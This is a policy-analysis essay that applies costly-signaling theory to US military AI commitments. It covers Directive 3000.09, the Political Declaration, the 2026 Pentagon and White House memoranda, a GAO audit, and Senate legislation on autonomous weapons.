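In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its statements believable. It can tie its hands, usually by making a public commitment that would embarrass it at home or abroad only if it broke its word. Or it can sink costs, by spending money or effort that it won't recover whatever it does later. Mobilizing troops is the usual example, although mobilization also makes a country readier to fight.

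Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's distinction combines two separate questions: whether the state pays now or later, and whether the final cost depends on what it does. Separating them gives four mechanisms. The two additional ones are installment costs, which a state will pay in future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can recover by doing what it said. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because they are expensive to build but reduce a country's losses if it carries out a threat to fight.

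Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The examples in the table adapt theirs to military systems.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | What changes the cost | Military AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Breaking the promise | A public commitment to test every autonomous vessel |
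| Sunk costs | Now | Nothing | A large new test range |
| Installment costs | Later | Nothing | Long-term funding for staff and equipment to verify systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Keeping the promise recovers some of it | Software designed so that engineers can see how it reaches its decisions |

Quek stresses that real signals usually mix several mechanisms. For example, a test range, which CSET would count as a sunk cost, is also partly a reducible cost. A careful military that uses the range recovers its money in weapons that work, while a careless one that leaves it idle recovers nothing. Software that engineers can inspect works similarly, since it helps only a military that looks for faults.

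Reducible costs therefore suit the American proposal fairly well. Such an investment would serve the United States' own interests and lose it nothing overall if it were careful, but would be wasteful if it were careless. The Pentagon's size weakens the signal, however. It can afford to build a test range for show, and a rival that sees ten programs using the range learns little about whether an eleventh skipped its tests.

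### Free to keep and expensive to break

A signal has to be costly only to a dishonest sender. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) makes this point about tied-hands commitments, which carry a penalty if broken. A government that intends to keep its word never incurs the penalty, so it can accept even a very large one. In principle, the United States can therefore make a believable promise at no cost to itself.

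How well such a promise works depends on whether anyone would notice a breach. Suppose a careless United States has prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5 if it rushes alone, 4 if both countries test and 2 if both rush. Suppose also that China will test only if the United States promises to, and that if the United States breaks its promise, China finds out with probability *v*, which lowers the American payoff by 5.

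- Making no promise brings 2, because both sides rush.
- Promising and testing brings 4.
- Promising and rushing brings 5 − 5*v*.

Lying is the best choice for the careless America only when *v* is below 0.2. If the promise concerns software and *v* is 0.1, lying brings 4.5. If it concerns how vessels behave at sea and *v* is 0.9, lying brings only 0.5, so the careless America promises and keeps its word.

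When *v* is 0.9, a careful America and a careless one will both test. China can't tell from the promise which one it faces, but it doesn't need to know. A promise can therefore reassure a rival about conduct without revealing anything about intentions, which is less than premise A5 requires. The reassurance also comes entirely from the penalty, which takes away a careless America's freedom to rush, so Conclusion B is true only of an America that never wants to rush.

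This creates a problem for premise B3, which holds that the United States can withdraw a promise with little penalty if its interests change. A small penalty makes a promise easy to withdraw, but it also stops the promise from constraining the government that made it. If the penalty in the example were 0.5 instead of 5, the careless America would lie even when it was certain to be caught. Kahn and Shugart would leave governments free to revise or suspend their promises, and this gives a rival less reason to rely on those promises.

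The United States could ease the problem by treating open withdrawal differently from secret breach. Suppose it could leave an agreement without penalty on six months' notice, but would face a heavy penalty if China caught it cheating before then. A careless America gains 5 only by rushing while China tests. If it gives notice first, China has time to rush too, and both get 2. Because giving notice removes most of the temptation, leaving can carry little or no penalty without making the promise worthless. The notice period must be longer than the time China needs to respond, so a right to suspend the rules immediately would not work.

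A promise won't reassure a rival if breaking it carries no penalty. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Yoder agrees, and adds that allies will punish a breach only if they care about the promise, matter to the United States, and have other partners they could turn to. An ally that fears China may be pleased to see Washington abandon a restriction meant to reassure Beijing.

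### What experiments have found

Most experiments on signals have studied threats. In December 2017 Quek gave 1,707 American adults a short story in which one country threatens to go to war over a piece of territory. Each participant read about one of the four mechanisms, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

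| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low level; for the other three mechanisms, a small cost was no better than none. Quek suggests that people may take a half-hearted signal as evidence of weak resolve. If reassurance works the same way, a defence ministry might do better to pay for something useful, such as inspectable software, than to make a small sacrifice for its own sake.

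The column of free signals is a reason for caution. A threat that costs nothing is the same whichever mechanism the story describes, yet the average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore made a difference of more than a point, which is more than raising the cost from 0 to 10 did for any mechanism except reducible costs.

Free threats did persuade many people. In the sunk-cost version, 54% of those who read about a free threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier games with real incentives, 51% of online players and 56% of players at MIT backed down after a free threat. Players with more reason to fight were also more likely to pay for a signal, but opponents backed down about as often whether or not a player paid. These results suggest that people don't follow the theory closely. They don't show how much a free statement achieves, because Quek did not include players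 who received no threat.

Politicians may respond to costly signals too. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. They found that both of Fearon's mechanisms affected how determined the members thought a leader was, and that the Israeli public responded to both as well.

Yoder gives two reasons why such results may not carry over to reassurance. A state that threatens by buying weapons can use them if it meant the threat, whereas a state that reassures by giving up weapons is weaker against everyone, including third parties. Even an honest government may therefore hesitate, which makes the signal less informative. Suppose a rival sees a 0.5 probability that America is careful, and a careful America would make a promise requiring sacrifice half the time and a careless one a quarter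 of the time. Seeing the promise would raise the rival's estimate to 2/3, compared with 0.8 if a careful America always made it. Promises that require no sacrifice from an honest state avoid this problem, which is an advantage of the American approach.

Yoder's other reason is that rivals often cannot tell what motivates a friendly act. China might want the South China Sea for resources, military advantage, control of shipping or reasons of national identity, and the United States cares about some of these motives much more than others. American testing is similarly ambiguous, because a government may test its drones thoroughly out of fear of an accidental war with China or because it wants them to work when it attacks. Even if China fully believed an American promise to test, the promise would reassure it only about accidents.

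The experiments on assurances mostly test what happens after a state breaks one. The evidence on how voters at home react is mixed. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, and Quek found a similar effect in 2017. But Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in 2023 and did not find the effect.

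There is better evidence that a state loses credibility abroad when it departs from a commitment. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) reports a May 2024 survey in which 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also learned that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All the respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

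Learning of the broken commitment cut the share who would believe China by 18 percentage points. The share who would believe Japan fell by 5 points, which could have been chance. On the full four-point scale, belief in China fell by 0.40 and belief in Japan by 0.16, and the gap between the two countries was statistically significant. Takei also describes an experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in which Americans considered an island dispute between China and Japan. Those who learned that China had broken its word in another dispute rated its assurances about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale.

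These findings support the idea that a country suffers for breaking a promise, and Takei concludes that this penalty can make assurances credible, with some limits. One limit is that participants still wanted to cooperate with the offending country on shared concerns. If governments behave the same way, other countries might still hold trade talks with the United States after it broke a promise about patrol boats.

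The difference between China and Japan is also awkward for the United States, because people seem to forgive an ally more readily than a rival. If this holds elsewhere, the audiences most likely to think less of America for breaking a promise are in China and Russia, where it has little credibility to lose. The audiences whose good opinion it values most, such as Japan's, would forgive it more easily. However, no participant in these experiments was Chinese or Russian, or an official deciding whether to believe a promise about military AI.

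### Showing evidence instead of making a promise

A government can also show its rival records it already has. A careful navy has test records, lists of faults it found and reports on near-accidents. It can release some of these with little extra work, while a navy that skipped its tests would have to invent them. Disclosure can therefore help a rival tell the two navies apart even if there is no penalty for lying.

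A published test procedure resembles a promise because it describes what a navy intends to do. A report on a failure is probably better evidence than either. If the US Navy explained how a vessel lost its link, what the software did next and which change fixed it, China could compare parts of the account with what its own ships had recorded. A careless navy might not know why its vessel failed, and would be reluctant to reveal that. CNAS (2024) lists how states might share the results of accidents and near-accidents as one of the open questions for uncrewed systems.

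In theory, disclosure can spread without any agreement. Once careful states publish their records, a state that publishes nothing looks careless, so moderately careful states publish too. Secrecy weakens this pressure because even a careful state often has good reason to stay silent. Suppose a careful America would release convincing records only 40% of the time, because at other times they would expose weaknesses, and a careless America could produce a convincing forgery 5% of the time. If China initially saw even odds that America was careful, publication would raise its estimate to 0.2 / 0.225, or about 89%, while silence would lower it only to 0.3 / 0.775, or about 39%.

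CSET recognizes this tension between transparency and security, and advises officials to consider both whether and how to reveal a capability. An invitation to watch a test, for example, might satisfy observers without giving them data to keep. CSET also warns that officials can misread a signal when they lack the context to assess the technology. A long list of faults might reassure an engineer but alarm a diplomat who doesn't know that every serious test program produces one.

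A rival also can't infer much about other systems from evidence about one. Patell and Guest observe that a rival needs to verify that the powerful AI systems it knows about behave as claimed and that there are no others. The first is hard, and the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. The US Navy, for example, could open the records of every vessel China had seen and still be rushing one that China had not. Disclosure should therefore work best for systems that the two sides meet regularly. It avoids the weakness of cheap talk, but it requires giving up some secrecy, so it isn't free in the sense that Conclusion B requires.

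### Statements that help states coordinate

Even cheap talk can be useful when both sides want the same outcome and only need to know what the other will do. If two navies have to choose a radio frequency for emergencies, either one can announce a frequency and the other has good reason to believe it, because a navy that then used a different frequency would only make its own vessels harder to reach.

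The testing game may not work like this, even though two stag-hunt states both like mutual testing best. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed why in 1990. In the first version of the game, a state that plans to rush gets 3 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival rushes. It wants its rival to test, just as a state that plans to test does, so either would promise to test. The promise is then weak evidence of what a state plans to do, although both states would honour it if they trusted each other.

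The result changes if rushing alone is bad enough. If its payoff falls from 3 to 1, a state that plans to rush would prefer its rival to rush too, since it would then get 2 instead of 1, and it would gain nothing by pretending to favor testing. A promise to test would therefore be believable without a penalty or any evidence. It is hard to know how often weapons testing fits this description.

Promises about how vessels behave in encounters are much easier to believe, because the United States would gain little in peacetime by lying about them. Suppose it announces that its uncrewed vessels slow down and hold their position when they lose contact with their operators. If they kept moving instead, a Chinese captain who believed the announcement might steer into one, and the United States would lose a vessel and perhaps start the crisis it wanted to avoid. The United States also gives up nothing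 by making the announcement if its vessels already behave that way.

CNAS (2024) also asks which unilateral statements could be a first step toward a full set of international rules. Announcements about what vessels do after a failure, what their lights mean and which frequencies they monitor are good candidates. Such statements are the clearest support for premise C, but they cover only a small part of military AI and stop being credible when a navy would benefit from confusing the other side. That could happen early in a crisis, when Washington might want its vessels to be hard to predict.

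### When power and governments change

A promise may not reassure a rival for long if the rival expects American power to grow. Patell and Guest study an extreme case, asking how the United States could show that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They worry that China or another adversary might start a preventive war if it expected American AI to give the United States a lasting and overwhelming advantage. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but a government might act on the fear of it.

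The model has three steps. America, which is either restrained or aggressive, sends a signal. Its rival then decides whether to attack before American power grows. If the rival waits, America gains the advantage and decides whether to use it, though a restrained America would not benefit from doing so.

Sunk costs cannot signal restraint in this model. Suppose America would lose 10 in a preventive war, and an aggressive America would gain 50 by dominating its rival later. A restrained America would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive America would therefore also deter the restrained one. A useful signal must be one that only the restrained America would send, but here the aggressive America gains more from appearing peaceful and so will spend more to do it.

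Tied hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain, which is 50 here. Both kinds of America then make the promise and keep it, as the careless America did when China could easily see a breach. But Patell and Guest doubt that an ordinary loss of reputation would be large enough. A country that dominated the world would care less what others thought of it, and a sum that seems huge now might seem trivial to a much richer America. They call this the power shift problem.

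American officials have also had to judge whether a rival's cooperation was sincere. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. Yoder notes that American observers could learn little about China's aims from this, because a hostile China would also have cooperated while it was weak, to avoid opposition that might slow its rise.

The other difficulty Patell and Guest raise, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change. Suppose the rival would lose 10 by attacking now and 100 if America later became aggressive. It will wait only if it puts the chance of American aggression at 10% or less. If each presidential election has a 4% chance of replacing a restrained government with an aggressive one, the chance over three elections is about 11.5%. That is above the rival's limit, so even an honest promise by the current president would not be enough.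 Past reversals of American policy make the problem harder to dismiss.

Their remedies show how much stronger reassurance might cost.

- Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, which would make a sudden attack harder to order and more embarrassing to defend.
- Regular diplomacy could show whether American aims were changing. Patell and Guest treat private assurances as cheap talk, but think repeated contact has some value for this reason.
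- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest call this idea speculative and far outside normal policy.

A signal of restraint can also cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons to promise restraint, rivals might conclude that it had discovered something new and speed up their own programs.

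Weak promises are more useful when the rival is uncertain about everything else. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give one country an overwhelming advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that Washington would use it against China. Multiplying these gives a 12% danger, just above the 10% at which attacking looks worthwhile. A promise that lowered the last figure to 30% would reduce the danger to 9%. By Bayes' rule, a promise could do that even if an aggressive America would make it 64% of the time. But a leader who was certain of the first two points would still put the danger at 30% after hearing the promise.

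## Whether declared commitments limit American military AI

Most of the United States' international promises about military AI began as instructions to its own officials. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012, adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and revised the directive in 2023. In February 2023 the State Department reworked much of this material into a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and invited other countries to endorse it. In the declaration, the United States therefore promises almost only what it would do anyway. The president who has since taken office wants to move faster.

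### The directive on autonomous weapons

The directive has never banned autonomous weapons. Its purpose, the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012, is to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Its central rule is that a weapon's commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. An officer who approves every shot is exercising judgment, but arguably so is one who switches a weapon on for an hour in waters where only enemy ships are likely to be.

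Other parts of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) are more exact. They require realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapons enter service. If later software changes go beyond what the officials approved, the weapon needs both approvals again.

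The directive's gaps cover cases close to the accidents that worry Horowitz and Scharre. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not govern the automatic cyber responses that Jiang fears. It also does not apply to unarmed craft, so it would cover the uncrewed vessel in the South China Sea only if the vessel carried weapons. Even an armed vessel could skip the senior review if the Pentagon meant it to fire by itself only at objects, only in defence of uncrewed craft, and with an operator supervising. This exemption depends on intended use, so a vessel designed for supervised use would have skipped the review even if its link later failed. The directive's rules on testing and human judgment would still apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also describes a waiver of the review for "urgent military need".

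### A declaration made from existing policy

Under the 2020 principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The table compares their wording with that of the directive and the declaration.

| Subject | Directive, 2023 version | Principles, 2020 | Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "Appropriate care" |
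| Testing | "Rigorous" checks and "realistic" trials | Testing across the "entire life cycles" of systems | "Appropriate and rigorous testing" |
| Senior oversight | Named officials approve most autonomous weapons twice | No rule | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses "effectively and appropriately" |
| Switching off | Clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions | The "ability to disengage or deactivate" | "Appropriate safeguards", such as deactivation |

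In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) trace several of the ten measures to these sources. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration, and Jenks advises the US Army's senior lawyer. They link the measure on senior oversight to the directive's reviews, for example, and the one on unintended bias to the "equitable" principle.

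The drafters loosened some of what they borrowed. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility, arguing that testing and safeguards should be stricter when a failure could have worse consequences. That is reasonable for a document that covers both payroll software and missiles, but the wording lets each government decide how strict to be.

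The text also became looser before most states endorsed it. In April 2023, CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* described the original declaration as urging states to maintain acceptable levels of human judgment. The final text requires "appropriate care" and enough training for "context-informed judgments", but does not mention judgment over the use of force. It also omits the earlier clause on nuclear weapons.

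The declaration gives rivals no way to check compliance. It calls for methods and data that a country's own defence personnel can audit, but Steene and Jenks note that outsiders gain no right to audit them. However, endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. Vergun (2023) reported 47 endorsers later that month in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 by March 2024, when the endorsers planned three working groups. Horowitz reports 60 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and counts the declaration as an existing confidence-building measure. The endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South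 Korea.

DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were missing from the declaration's list of endorsers in late 2023. It suggests that China and Russia may have objected more to the American authorship than to the contents, and that Israel and Ukraine stayed out because they were using AI in their wars. If so, the declaration appealed mainly to countries that had little immediate use for what it discouraged. China and Russia are not known to have joined since, so neither has promised the United States anything under it.

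### Summits and UN votes

The United States launched the declaration at the first international summit on responsible AI in the military domain, held in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both supported that summit's call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China did.

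American votes at the UN changed in a similar way. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. It also voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI, which Russia and North Korea opposed. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a new resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

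Neither change clearly broke the declaration. Endorsers promised to support "other appropriate efforts" towards responsible use, and a government can always decide that a particular resolution is not appropriate. But within three years it was clear that the declaration had not made the United States a steady supporter of such texts.

### Speed as the new priority

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda that, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Until then, the Pentagon had used "Responsible AI" to mean putting the 2020 principles into practice. Under the new strategy, according to the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, it means using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defence Secretary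 Pete Hegseth also ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models.

That order fits poorly with the 2020 principles and the declaration, which both call for "explicit, well-defined uses". The Pentagon could answer that "any lawful use" only stops companies from setting limits, and that it will still define a use for each project. But a general-purpose language model given to thousands of people is hard to test "within" its defined uses if they may use it for almost anything.

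On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. He orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The campaign group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), considers the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties lip service.

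The memorandum is more mixed than either description suggests. It requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", calls for a test range, and gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing. This supports premise B1, since even an administration impatient with rules wants reliable weapons. But Trump does not repeat the directive's phrase about human judgment or mention the Political Declaration. The administration is not known to have withdrawn from the declaration or reaffirmed it. In 2023 CNAS warned that the declaration could "die on the vine" without significant American effort.

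The new directive was due by 3 September. No updated version was public in early December, although the Pentagon may have written one without releasing it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer describe American policy.

Military doctrine had already begun to change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The guidance says that a human initiates actions in current practice, but it envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that faster warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that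 the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to begin the command's initial operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

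In September Trump ruled out slowing down, and in November he promised "joint guardrails" with China, but he is not known to have connected the guardrails to the directive or the declaration. His June memorandum seeks a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is close to what China's position papers ask countries not to pursue. A Chinese planner who reads both American documents will probably give the memorandum more weight, because it is newer and American officials have orders to carry it out.

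### What the auditors found

The GAO report gives some evidence of what the government does, beyond the intentions stated in policy documents. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. The sample is small, since the Pentagon had 378 such projects in February 2026, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI come from a 2021 memorandum on applying the ethical principles. Most of the teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although both the tenets and the declaration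 call for some form of monitoring.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Some of this neglect therefore began before the new strategy, and part of it began under Biden.

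These findings complicate the idea of promising what the United States would do anyway. Careful testing and monitoring may well serve American interests, but a large organisation does not always act in its own interests. Some offices are short of staff, and a project manager with a deadline may value monitoring less than the country should. Even a promise that leaves the nation no worse off overall may require money and effort from particular officials, who may not provide them.

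A rival may also learn more from the audit than from the declaration, because Congress's auditors do not work for the Pentagon and published facts that embarrassed it. Beijing gets a partial check on American conduct without negotiating for inspections, although this audit's findings were not very reassuring.

### How a free promise can come to bind

The best evidence that a voluntary policy can become an obligation comes from Congress. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, records an enacted provision on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon can still waive the senior review in an emergency, but it can no longer keep the decision purely internal. The provision's strength depends on the directive, however, and if the Pentagon rewrote the directive to require review of fewer weapons, it would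 have fewer waivers to report.

A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would go much further. Liang reports that it would write the directive's existing review process into law, along with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that records show how the weapon selected its targets. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near-accidents, and sharing those records could reassure a rival. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its drafters evidently did not expect the rules to prevent wide use.

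Liang attributes the Senate's sudden interest to unease about the administration's changes. As long as the Pentagon kept the directive in place, few legislators saw a need to write it into law. The prospect of a looser directive gave them a reason to take the decision away from the Pentagon. Easy withdrawal can therefore be partly self-defeating, because legislators may respond by making it harder.

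But the bill may not pass. In July, the House approved its own version 216 to 212, which has less detail on autonomous weapons and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate version failed a procedural vote that month. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final text. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee that wrote the Senate bill. His proposal with Chris Coons supplied much of the Senate language, so the idea will probably return.

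A senator and government auditors have also used the policies to hold the Pentagon to account. A week after Trump ordered the rewrite, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the dangers if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The GAO audit's survey measured projects against the 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets are only a memo and not an instruction. They still gave her team a standard. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations but has changed little so far, and it told them that it was unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

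A government that hosts American drones could refuse to let them fly if it thought the United States had abandoned human judgment. That would be a real penalty, but no ally is publicly known to have refused access for this reason. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego presented his letter as a demand to protect allied forces and civilians in host countries as well as Americans. The letter is evidence that an American politician expects allies to care, but it does not directly show that they do.

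The effect of reputation is difficult to trace because governments rarely record that they kept a rule to protect it. The change in American votes suggests that concern for reputation has had little influence lately. The United States had sponsored its own declaration with 60 endorsers, yet it voted against most of them on autonomous weapons and declined to sign in A Coruña. This may have done harm that is not yet visible, such as making other states less willing to follow the next American proposal.

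Some critics fear that democracies keep their promises more strictly than their rivals do. Auditors, senators and journalists can embarrass an American official who ignores a policy, and nobody in China or Russia has comparable freedom. The Soviet breach of the biological weapons treaty is an example of this imbalance. Military AI does not yet allow a fair comparison, because outsiders cannot see how closely China follows its own principles. The audit found that the Pentagon follows its principles unevenly.

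Finally, a promise can come to bind a country when the country's wishes change. In 2020 the Pentagon had little reason to want AI that initiated attacks, but in the April doctrine its planners write that it may need completely autonomous systems. The declared commitments have not yet prevented this, because the directive permits such weapons after a review and the declaration requires little more than care, testing and oversight. Even a person who only monitors a system might count as "involved" as Bessent's account of Shenzhen uses the word. A promise that a human would approve every shot would have become restrictive within a few years.

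### Too strict or too loose

Critics who want faster adoption complain that such commitments slow American forces while rivals ignore them, and they can cite the directive's reviews as an example. In a long war, both sides may change their software every few months to defeat the other's countermeasures. Suppose each of the two approvals took three weeks and an American program needed a substantial change every 13 weeks. If the engineers could do nothing useful in the meantime, the program would spend six of every 13 weeks waiting for approval. These invented figures probably exaggerate the delay, since the approvals could overlap with other work and officials could use the waiver, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say by how much. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it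 has applied the directive.

The audit's evidence does not support this criticism. Six of the ten parts of the Pentagon the auditors surveyed said more sharing of guidance and good practice would help them, and four had run into problems while the council was not meeting. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be seen as the same thing as operationally effective AI. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly argued that trust in AI would speed its adoption by overcoming hesitation. These people had reasons to defend the program they worked on or studied, but their answers suggest that a lack of help caused some of the delay.

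Even if the reviews are slow, the declaration does not cause the delay, because it does not specify how many officials must approve a weapon or how often. The Pentagon could replace two rounds of approval with one signature and still say that senior officials were exercising effective oversight. It could therefore remove most of the delay without leaving the declaration. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours the narrower change of keeping the directive's structure and tightening its definitions.

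Critics on the opposite side object to this flexibility. If the declaration would permit almost any weapon the Pentagon is likely to want, endorsing it may mainly make existing plans look responsible. It would not have prevented the April doctrine or the new command. An official can defend a controversial weapon by citing the review it passed, and the public seldom learns what the reviewers asked.

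A contract dispute supports this view, because the government was much less willing to accept a limit that someone else could enforce than one it could waive itself. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The directive allowed the Pentagon to approve such a weapon itself or waive the review, but the contract required Anthropic's consent. In his June memorandum, Trump then told agencies to ensure that no company could prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

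The declared commitments have had some effect, despite the critics' objections. The 2020 principles and the memorandum that followed gave the auditors an agreed standard for the ten projects, which they would otherwise have lacked. The Senate committee could also write the directive's review process into law instead of inventing one. The practical effect of a vague commitment seems to depend on whether someone with independent power uses it.

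### What easy withdrawal does to trust

Events in the first half of 2026 indicate that the United States kept its freedom of action. In those six months, the Pentagon redefined responsible AI, approved doctrine that foresees fully autonomous systems, and received orders to rewrite its main policy on autonomous weapons. It needed no permission from other endorsers, gave them no formal notice, and faced no public penalty. This is good evidence for premise B3, that the country can withdraw without serious consequences if its interests change, at least while the commitments remain political and vague.

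American policy changed while the Political Declaration remained in place, so a rival such as China can infer little from the Declaration's survival about how the Pentagon will behave. The yearly review of the directive adds to the uncertainty. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Regular revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it means a foreign government can rely on any particular rule for only about a year.

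Suppose China is deciding how carefully to test a boat it will field in four years, and it believes the United States will test its own boats thoroughly only while the directive requires it. If each yearly review has a 10% chance of removing the requirement, the chance that it survives four reviews is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just below the two-thirds at which China would choose to test in the first version of the game described earlier. If the requirement were a law with a 2% chance of repeal each year, its chance of surviving four years would be about 92%, and China would test. The percentages are invented, but the example shows how a sincere American policy can fail to reassure a rival simply because it is easy to change.

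Writing the policy into law would give up some of the freedom that made the promise attractive. For nuclear launch the loss would be small, since the Senate's ban would forbid something no American president has been willing to do. For drones and patrol boats the loss would depend on the wording. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would leave the Pentagon nearly as free as it is now, but Beijing would learn little more from it than it already knows. Beijing would learn much more from a law that required a person to approve every shot, but such a law would also rule out the weapons that, according to the April doctrine, American forces may need.
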